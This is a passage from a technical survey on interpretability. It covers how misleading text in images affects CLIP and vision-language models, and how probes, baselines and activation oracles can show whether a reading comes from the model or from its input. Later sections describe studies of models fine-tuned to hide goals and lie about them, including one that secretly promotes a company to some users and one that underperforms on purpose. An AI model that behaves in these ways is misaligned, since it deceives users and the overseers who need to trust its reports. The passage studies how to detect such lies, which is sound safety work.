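| Study | What it suppresses | Labelled objects: before / after | Ordinary photographs: before / after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Materzyńska and colleagues | Half the dimensions of the final vector | 49.4 / 77.2 | 56.7 / 50.4 |
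| Hufe and colleagues | Heads that attend to text | 51.2 / 70.7 | 81.2 / 81.0 |
| Liu and colleagues | Heads that attend to text and pass it on | 51.3 / 78.7 | 81.5 / 81.0 |

The figures in the last column aren't directly comparable, because Materzyńska and colleagues used all 1,000 ImageNet classes and the other studies used 100. Still, suppressing a few heads seems to reduce accuracy much less than discarding half the vector.

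The methods that remove heads are weaker evidence than the projection about what CLIP had represented, because removing heads may make an object readable that wasn't readable before. The projection changes nothing inside CLIP and reads the same vector that produced the wrong answer. It raised accuracy by 27.8 points, so it must have corrected the answers for at least 27.8% of the photographs, more than half of the 50.6% that CLIP got wrong. So when CLIP's answer follows the label, the object is often still decodable from its final vector.

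### Heads that read, and heads that name

The language model inside a vision-language model is a second place where words and objects can interfere with each other. *How Do Large Vision-Language Models See Text in Image?* (2025) identifies what it calls OCR (optical character recognition) heads. It scores each head by how consistently the head retrieves text from the relevant image patches as the model writes that text out.

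In Qwen3-VL models, OCR heads lie mostly in the late layers. *Using OCR Heads to Verbalize Image Semantics* (2026) replaced the outputs of the top 10% with their averages, after which the models could no longer transcribe text. Replacing the same number of random late heads did less damage. When a model was asked to transcribe a cartoon's subtitle, two of the OCR heads attended to the subtitle, but when it was asked which animal was in the picture, they attended to the mouse. These heads seem to turn whatever the question is about into words, whether lettering or an object.

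*From Retrieval to Recognition* (2026) adds that in Qwen2-VL and Qwen3-VL these heads overlap with general heads for retrieving and copying text. A label in a picture may therefore affect the answer in much the same way as a false statement in a document, where heads that copy from the prompt compete with heads that favour learned answers. Researchers also can't expect to remove a label's influence by switching off the OCR heads, as they can with the text heads in CLIP, because the model needs some of the same heads to name the object.

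Suppressing text heads in the image encoder alone doesn't help much either. Liu and colleagues did this in seven vision-language models and asked questions about pictures with misleading text. Average accuracy rose by 1.0 to 1.6 points in the Qwen3-VL models, by 1.5 to 1.7 in Gemma 3 and by 0.2 or less in InternVL3.5. The language model still receives every patch, so it may recognize the words and give them weight. *QuISE* (2026) describes this as a tendency to treat text in an image as semantic evidence. Liu and colleagues may also have suppressed the wrong heads. These encoders often lack a class token, so the researchers used the first patch as a substitute when scoring the heads.

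The prompt also changes what the patches encode. *Linguistic Context Recodes Visual Representations in Vision-Language Models* (2026) put a question before the picture and trained probes on the patches over each object to predict whether the question referred to that object. Accuracy started near chance in the early layers and peaked in the middle to late ones. It stayed at chance in every layer when there was no question or when the text described all the objects. An object probe should therefore be trained and tested with the same kind of prompt, because otherwise a change in its score may come from the question instead of the label.

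### Can the object be read when the answer is wrong?

For CLIP, the projection gives a fairly direct answer. For vision-language models, the closest evidence comes from conflicts that don't involve a written label.

*Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* (2026) used pictures altered so that the number of some feature differs from the familiar number. A dog with five legs would be an example. Here the picture conflicts with learned knowledge. At every layer of the language model, the study used a small neural network as a probe to read a count from 1 to 9 from the last token of the prompt. For pictures where the model answered with the familiar number, the study checked whether the probe gave the correct count a probability above 50% at any intermediate layer where it was over 90% accurate. It did in 49.8% of these cases for a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters and in 62.5%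 for one with 7 billion. Later layers favoured the familiar number.

That looks like override, where the right answer leads at first and the wrong one then replaces it. The percentages may be somewhat too high, because a case counted if the probe succeeded at any one of many layers. In the remaining cases, the model may have miscounted, or it may have represented the correct count in a form the probe missed.

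The gap was even larger when one visual cue contradicted another. *Seeing Depth but Choosing Cues in Vision-Language Models* (2026) asked which of two objects was closer, using rendered scenes in which the objects' vertical positions suggested the wrong answer. Qwen answered correctly in 42.8% of cases, while a readout from the vectors that represent the two objects was correct in 99.0%. The readout was therefore correct on at least 98% of the questions Qwen got wrong.

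The result also depends on which token position the probe reads. At the last token, the study trained one probe to name the closer object and another to give the letter of the correct option. Swapping the options changes the letter but not the object, so one probe can succeed where the other fails, and the letter was sometimes easy to read when the object was not. A researcher who probed only the last token for the object could wrongly conclude that the model had lost it. *Signals Are Present, Predictions Fail* (2026) tested models on diagrams and found that information linearly readable in LLaVA-1.5's image encoder was still present at the image positions in the language model, even though the models' predictions failed.

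Probes can also miss information that the model has. *Decoder-as-a-Probe* (2026) lists five visual concepts on which a vision-language model was at least 93% accurate while no linear probe exceeded 67%. Three concerned parts of a person, such as hair or skin, which cover only a few patches. The probes read an average over all the patches of the region, which may have diluted the information. For the same reason, a probe could miss a label's effect on a small object, or the label could seem to erase the model's representation of the object.

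These results make it likely, but don't establish, that the apple can often still be read from a vision-language model's representations when the model answers "iPod". A written label adds a competing name to the picture, unlike an extra leg or a misleading position. Testing this would require photographs in which objects and labels vary independently, with separate scores for the cases where the model names the label.

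### Two texts in one picture

Models sometimes give no sign that a picture contains a second message. İncidelen, Kashkash and colleagues (*Sorry Robot, Happy Human*, 2026) used 300 images in which two texts of equal length occupy the same space, one in thin, sharp outlines and the other in soft shading. Neither text labels an object, so the images test only whether a model can report both. They tested six commercial models: Claude Sonnet 5 and Haiku 4.5, the Luna and Terra versions of GPT-5.6, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite.

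| Readers | Large image: outlined / shaded text | Small image: outlined / shaded text |
|---|---|---|
| Ten people | 99.7 / 96.3 | 0 / 98.7 |
| Six models | 80.3–99.7 / 0–1.0 | 0 / 93.7–100 |

The numbers are percentages of texts transcribed without error. The large images measured 512 by 512 pixels and the small ones 64 by 64, which is too coarse to show the outlines. All six models could read the shaded text once the outlines were gone, so they had no general difficulty with blurry letters. In the large images, they seem to have read the sharp outlined text instead of the shaded text.

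Telling the models that there were two texts and how to find each hardly helped. Most models reported a second text more often, but it was usually unrelated to the real one. Sometimes, though, a model got a few letters of the shaded text right and filled in the rest with plausible guesses. Some information about the shaded text must therefore have reached the part of the model that writes the answer. İncidelen and colleagues had no access to the models' hidden states, so their results can't show whether the image encoder discarded the rest or the language model failed to use it.

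## How can one check that a reading comes from the model and not from the text?

Suppose a probe correctly identifies Paris as the capital of France. The answer may come from what the model learned in training, but the prompt may also have contained it, or the probe may have memorized it from its own training labels. If the probe is another language model rather than a small classifier, the answer may come from that model's own training. The accuracy figure looks the same in all of these cases, so researchers compare it with the accuracy they get when one of these sources is removed or changed.

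### Random labels

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a test of how much the probe itself contributes. They studied ELMo, an early language model, with probes that assign each word one of 45 parts of speech. Their control task gives every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech and keeps it wherever the word occurs, so "cat" might always count as an adverb. Grammar is no help with such labels, and a probe can only succeed by recognizing each word and memorizing its label. Selectivity is the difference between the two scores:

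$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

A linear probe was 97.2% accurate on the real labels and 71.2% on the random ones, so its selectivity was 26.0 points. A small neural network with 1,000 hidden units was 97.3% and 92.8% accurate, so its selectivity was only 4.5 points. The network was very slightly more accurate on the real labels, but it could have reached nearly the same score by memorizing. Cutting it to 10 hidden units lowered its accuracy by 0.1 points and raised its selectivity to 16.6.

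For a truth probe, a similar control would label each city "true" or "false" at random. If the probe did badly on these labels, its success on the real ones probably didn't come from just memorizing cities. The control has to match the shortcut a probe could be using. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict whether patching in a hidden state from a chain of written reasoning would succeed. Earlier positions succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. One control therefore shuffled the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat this control, by an average of 0.284 in AUROC for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

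Some researchers doubt that random labels make a good comparison. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the best solution to a control task with such labels is pure memorization, which makes the task unlike natural language. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that one kind of probe reached 74.48% on random parts of speech. By that measure it would be the least selective probe in the study, but another test indicated the opposite. Hidden states already record which word they belong to, which is much of what the control task requires, so a probe's success on the task is partly due to the hidden states.

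*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, treats high selectivity as a sign that the representation encodes the property, but the property may still come from the prompt. For example, a probe that recovers Alice's verdict on a film, as stated in the prompt, could be highly selective.

### Labels from a different world

Jin and Rinard (2024), in *Latent Causal Probing*, replaced random labels with labels from an imaginary world that is just as easy to learn about as the real one. They trained a model with 350 million parameters on programs that steer a robot around a grid. Each training example showed the starting grid, the final grid and the list of actions, but not the grids in between. They then used probes to try to read the robot's position and direction after each action, and whether it was facing a rock.

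The true rules of this world can raise a probe's accuracy in three ways. They shape the text on which the model trains, they determine the probe's training labels, and they determine the labels that score the probe. Only the effect through the model's training text shows what the model learned. Let $A(X,Y)$ be the probe's accuracy when the model has trained in world $X$ and the probe's labels come from world $Y$. If $M$ is the true world and $M'$ is one with different rules, the model's contribution is

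$$A(M,M) - A(M',M)$$

Measuring this directly would mean training a second model in $M'$, which is too expensive for large models. Jin and Rinard keep the original model and change the labels instead. In their $M'$, "turn right" turns the robot left, "turn left" moves it forward, and "move" turns it right. Since the two sets of rules are equally hard to learn, $A(M,M')$ should be no lower than $A(M',M)$, and therefore

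$$A(M,M) - A(M',M) \;\ge\; A(M,M) - A(M,M')$$

If the right-hand side is positive, the model must have contributed something.

In the experiment, it was positive but small. Probes with hidden layers were about 48 to 51% accurate for the steps at which a training program could have ended, and the difference on the right was 12 to 15 points. For the other steps, they were 52 to 58% accurate, but the difference was only 4 to 7 points. Higher accuracy therefore didn't mean the model had contributed more. Swapping only "left" and "right" gave a difference close to zero, because the robot's path usually became a mirror image and most of the labels hardly changed. So a result near zero can also mean the imaginary world was too similar to the real one.

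The method requires facts that could have been different. Jin and Rinard note that it is hard to say what text would look like if "dog" were an adverb. Capital cities are easier, because researchers can implant a false capital by fine-tuning a copy of the model. So for single facts, researchers can do the retraining that Jin and Rinard had to avoid.

### A reader that sees only the text

A text-only baseline is a predictor that uses the model's input text but not its hidden states. If it does as well as the probe, the test gives no evidence that the hidden states provided any information beyond the text.

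Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, applied the text-only baseline to methods that put hidden states into words. In these methods, a second language model, the reader, answers questions about the hidden states of a target model. Patchscopes copies a single hidden state into a prompt for the reader and needs no training. Latent Interpretation Tuning (LIT) trains the reader to answer questions and gives it the hidden states for every token at one layer. For example, the input might name a country and the question might ask for its currency. The baseline received only the text of the input and the question.

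| Reader | What it receives | Llama 3.1 8B | Ministral 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIT | Hidden states over all tokens | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Patchscopes | One hidden state | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| Text-only baseline | The input text | 0.64 | 0.68 |

Patchscopes did worst even though the scoring favoured it. Li and colleagues inserted the hidden state at each layer of the reader in turn and counted Patchscopes as correct if any of the outputs contained the right answer.

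A tie between LIT and the baseline doesn't show that LIT ignores the hidden states. The reader and the target were copies of the same model, and the baseline was to ask the target directly, so a reader that faithfully reported what the target knows about currencies would score about as well as the baseline. The test therefore can't distinguish a faithful reader from one that works out which country the text named and then answers from its own knowledge.

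Li and colleagues next checked whether that shortcut is possible. They trained a separate model on 8.8 million web passages to reconstruct the input text from hidden states at layer 15, then gave only the reconstructed text to Llama. When the reconstruction used the hidden states of all tokens, Llama again averaged 0.64. With a single hidden state, the best average was about 0.31, somewhat below that of Patchscopes. But Patchscopes fell to about 0.10 when it could read only from layer 15 and write to only one layer. The hidden states therefore preserve enough of the text for a reader to answer without learning anything else about the target model, though the test can't show that LIT works this way.

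### When the reader and the target know different things

To test whether the answers reflect the target models' knowledge or the readers', Li and colleagues trained the target models on biographies of invented people that the readers had never seen. Each person had a country, a favourite food and four other attributes.

In one version, the attributes fitted stereotypes about the person's name. The text-only baseline named the right country in 36% of cases, and LIT did so in 72%. When Li and colleagues shuffled the attributes among the people and trained a target on the result, LIT's accuracy fell to 3%. Its answers matched the original, stereotyped attributes better than the shuffled ones the target had learned. In a third version, both the names and the attributes were made up. The target had learned these facts, but neither LIT nor Patchscopes gave any right answers.

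The reverse test gives stronger evidence. Li and colleagues trained the reader, LIT, on invented people and gave it hidden states from a target model that had never been exposed to them. LIT still gave the right answer in 12 to 45% of cases, depending on the attribute. Some of these answers may have been lucky guesses, because each attribute had at most ten possible values, but even those guesses came from the reader, since the target had no information about these people.

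The task partly explains the low scores in the earlier tests. A model that has just read a person's name may not have retrieved that person's favourite food. Li and colleagues trained a logistic probe on the target's hidden states for a larger set of invented people, and it averaged only about 25% accuracy.

In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained readers on a wider range of tasks, including predicting the text before or after a given hidden state. They then ran their own version of the test with shuffled attributes, using prompts that contained only "My name is" and a name. Accuracy rose from about 5% for an untrained reader to about 14% for the open-weight models, and to 35% for Claude Haiku 3.5. The results are modest, but neither the prompt nor the reader's training contained the answers, so any accuracy beyond guessing must have come from the target's hidden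 states.

Karvonen and colleagues also tried to remove the text by subtraction. They ran the same prompt $x$ through a model before and after fine-tuning and gave the oracle only the difference,

$$d = h_{\text{tuned}}(x) - h_{\text{base}}(x)$$

Anything both models represent the same way cancels out. The oracle could detect from an innocuous prompt that one model had been fine-tuned on risky financial advice.

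Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, tried to make reconstructing the text less useful during the reader's training. A language model split the target's written reasoning in two and wrote a question about the second part. The question had to be hard to answer from the text of the first part, but plausibly answerable from its hidden states. Replacing older questions with these raised the oracle's score on their benchmark from 0.244 to 0.310, where 0 is chance, and further changes raised it to 0.435. In a separate task, the original oracle had to explain why Qwen3-8B was about to abandon a line of reasoning. It scored 1.26 out of 5 when it received only the last token's hidden state, and 2.10 when it received the hidden states of the last 50 tokens, which beat a text-only baseline.

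Oracles still often invent answers. Bauer and colleagues reduced this by asking the same question ten times and keeping an answer only if at least eight of the ten agreed. In a task where the oracle had to find a secret word, accuracy rose from 46.6% to 94.3%, but only 19.4% of cases passed the filter. Checking for agreement can't replace a test with mismatched knowledge, because a reader that answers from its own knowledge may also give the same answer every time.

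*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) trains two language models together. One describes a target model's hidden state in words, and the other rebuilds the hidden state from that description. This training rewards accurate descriptions, but it doesn't by itself rule out readings that come from the text. The target model computes its hidden states from the input, so a description that only repeated the input could allow a very good reconstruction. Accurate reconstruction also doesn't guarantee that every statement in a description is true. Neuronpedia's online demonstration, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), warns that the explanations can be incorrect.

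### The same claim from a different source

A researcher can also keep the claim that Lyon is the capital of France and change who makes it. A probe of learned knowledge should give the same score whatever the source. If the score is much higher when the claim comes from an article than when it is a user's opinion, the probe is responding to something about the source, or to how much weight the model gives it. In Shapira and colleagues' experiments, credible sources changed models' answers more often than users did, so a probe that only predicts the model's answer should fail this test.

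A constant score is much less informative, because a probe that only detects the word "Lyon", like the mention probes in the box experiments, would also produce a constant score. Researchers therefore also need to change what the text asserts, as Schouten and colleagues did with affirmed and denied premises.

### The same denial from a different model

The opposite control keeps the text the same and changes the model. Sutradhar and Roger used it in their comparison with the Jacobian lens, where models with different training read the same false facts. *Telling FIBS* applies the idea to lies.

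In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) try to detect statements that a model believes to be false. They call such a statement a contextual falsehood if earlier text in the conversation clearly contradicts it. For example, an assistant might report that a program passed its tests when the results above show that it failed. Anyone who reads the conversation can detect a falsehood of this kind. They call the rest introspective falsehoods. Detecting these requires knowing something about the model, such as what it says when nothing pushes it towards a particular answer, or what it learned in training.

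False claims about well-known facts are a special case, which Hollinsworth and colleagues call pseudo-contextual. If an assistant says that Lyon is the capital of France, the conversation may contain nothing that contradicts it, but any competent model has learned that the capital is Paris. A text-only baseline with geographical knowledge could detect the error without information about the particular model. Statements about well-known facts are the most common test statements in research on truth probes, but they are badly suited to showing that a reading comes from the model.

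Hollinsworth and colleagues trained their probes mainly on contextual falsehoods, using 163,016 conversations. They then tested the probes on versions of Qwen3.6-27B that had been fine-tuned to pursue a hidden goal and deny having it. In the clearest test, two of these models denied having the same goal, which only one of them had. The researchers removed the models' written reasoning so that the two sets of conversations had the same structure. A probe that reads several layers and tokens separated the lies from the honest denials with an AUROC of 99.5%. At a fixed threshold, it caught 94% of the lies and wrongly flagged 3% of the honest denials.

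A reader that saw only the words would have little evidence for telling the two models apart. The models may still phrase their denials slightly differently, and a text-only baseline on these conversations would show whether the wording is enough to distinguish them. Fine-tuning also changes hidden states in many ways, so the two models could receive different scores for reasons unrelated to lying.

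Comparisons within one model avoid that last problem. Hollinsworth and colleagues asked each of eight models about its own hidden goal and about goals that it didn't have. The probe's AUROC was at least 0.81 for seven of the models. The questions differed in that test, but another test changed only one line of the system prompt. One model secretly promotes a fictional company, Bird Labs, to users on the "enterprise" tier and behaves normally with those on the "free" tier. The probe flagged 94% of its denials under the enterprise tier, where they were lies, and 2% under the free tier, where they were true.

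The probe was not clearly better than the model's own report. After each denial, the researchers asked the model whether it had responded truthfully and compared the probabilities of "Yes" and "No". The median AUROC was 0.91 for both methods. The self-report comes from the same model, so this result doesn't show that the probe's reading comes from the text. But a researcher who can see the model's output probabilities may not need to examine its internals.

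The eighth model deliberately does badly at mathematics in English. The probe's AUROC was 0.63, but it rose to 0.93 when the conversation began with an example of the model underperforming. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the example leads the model to believe that it has the hidden goal. But the example also puts evidence of the behaviour into the text, which makes the model's later denial closer to a contextual falsehood. The probe may have improved because it detected that evidence.

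### Why earlier lie detectors did worse

A false statement from a fine-tuned model is a lie only if the model believes the opposite. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) points out that a model trained to say that the sky is green may have come to believe it, or may have learned to give that reply automatically.

Cooney and colleagues therefore trained 13 models whose written reasoning mentions a hidden belief or behaviour but whose answers deny it. They also tested some of the models on tasks outside that training. One model assumes that the user is a woman. When it translated a user's first-person sentence into French, it chose feminine word forms, although the prompt didn't state the user's gender. The versions built on Qwen 3.6 27B showed the intended assumption in 78% of such tasks.

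They then compared lies that a prompt requested with lies that came from training. The table gives the median result for each detector. Balanced accuracy is the average of the detector's accuracy on lies and its accuracy on honest answers, so guessing gives 0.5.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy: prompted / trained | AUROC: prompted / trained |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the answer | 0.85 / 0.52 | 0.91 / 0.75 |
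| Probe on the reply to "did you lie?" | 0.81 / 0.65 | 0.87 / 0.75 |
| Classifier using replies to unrelated questions | 0.85 / 0.50 | 0.93 / 0.62 |

AUROC fell less than balanced accuracy for all three detectors, so part of the failure came from thresholds that no longer suited the models. A language model that read the written reasoning did much better, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82. But Cooney and colleagues had selected training examples in which the reasoning revealed the belief, which gave that method an advantage.

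Liars' Bench (2025), a set of tests by Kretschmar and colleagues that covers both prompted and trained lies, had already produced similar results. Cooney and colleagues report that two common kinds of detector had near-chance balanced accuracy in many of the benchmark's settings. One was a probe on hidden states, and the other used the model's replies to unrelated questions.

These results conflict less with those of Hollinsworth and colleagues than they seem to. Seven of the eight models in *Telling FIBS* came from Cooney and colleagues, so the models weren't the main difference. When Hollinsworth and colleagues used similar control questions, their new probe had a median AUROC of 0.94, compared with 0.75 for the better of the earlier probes. Simpler probes trained on the same data as the new one, but reading only one token at one layer, reached 0.74 to 0.86, depending on the layer. Reading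 more of the hidden states therefore seems to explain about half of the improvement or more. However, that comparison left the models' written reasoning in the conversation, and the reasoning revealed the hidden goal. The comparison shows that the new probe is a better lie detector, but only the tests without the reasoning help show whether a reading comes from the model or the text.

### Interventions on the hidden states

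Patching, steering and pruning can show that a model uses the information a probe has found, but not where that information came from. For example, if an article has led a model to answer "Lyon", steering against the direction that represents the article's claim may restore the answer "Paris". A researcher could then easily mistake that direction for one that represents learned knowledge.

Jin and Rinard distinguish interventions on a model's hidden states from interventions on its input and on its training data. Changing the source of a claim is an intervention on the input, and comparing two differently trained models is an intervention on the training data. To show that a reading comes from learned knowledge and that the model uses it, a researcher needs to intervene on both the training data and the hidden states.

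A researcher could also combine the two by stopping the later tokens from attending to the article and then repeating the reading. If the probe's score for "Lyon is the capital of France" fell sharply, the original score had depended on the article. If the score stayed the same, that would suggest it hadn't depended on the article, provided no other part of the prompt contained the same claim.

### A worked check on the Lyon example

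Suppose a researcher wants a probe that reads what a model has learned about capital cities. She gives the model an accurate encyclopedia article about a country, followed by a sentence that names the country's capital. Half of these sentences name the correct city. She then trains a linear probe on the hidden state at the end of the sentence. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Check | What the researcher does | Invented result | Outcome |
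|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary accuracy | Tests the probe on new articles | 96% | Pass |
| Random labels | Gives each city a random label and retrains the probe | 61% | Pass |
| Different source | Has an article, a user and a novel each say that the capital is Paris, then scores "Paris is the capital of France" | 0.94, 0.92 and 0.93 | Pass |
| Steering | Pushes false sentences along the probe's direction | The model calls 80% of them true | Pass |
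| Text-only baseline | Checks by a simple rule whether the sentence names the same capital as the article | 97% | Fail |
| Different model | Gives the false article about Lyon, then "Lyon is the capital of France", to the original model and to a copy trained to believe it | 0.93 and 0.94 | Fail |

The training articles were all accurate, so a sentence was true exactly when it agreed with its article. A probe that detects this agreement would produce every result in the table. Its selectivity would be 35 points because comparing two names doesn't require memorizing any cities. It would pass the test of sources because all three sources name Paris. Steering would work if the model uses agreement with the article to determine what it calls true.

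The text-only baseline shows that the accuracy test was too easy, but it doesn't show what the probe reads. A probe that read learned knowledge would also score about 96% on accurate articles and would look no better than the simple rule. To find out what the probe reads, the researcher compares the two models, after confirming that, without any article, the original answers "Paris" and the copy answers "Lyon". A probe of learned knowledge should then give the sentence a low score in the original and a high one in the copy. The scores are almost the same, so they don't depend on what the two models learned about France.

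The probe could still be tracking what the article asserts, or only detecting that the article and the sentence name the same city. Testing it on an article that denies the claim would distinguish these two possibilities, as a denial did with Alice's opinions. If the article said that Lyon had never been the capital, only a probe that matched names would still give the sentence a score near 0.93.
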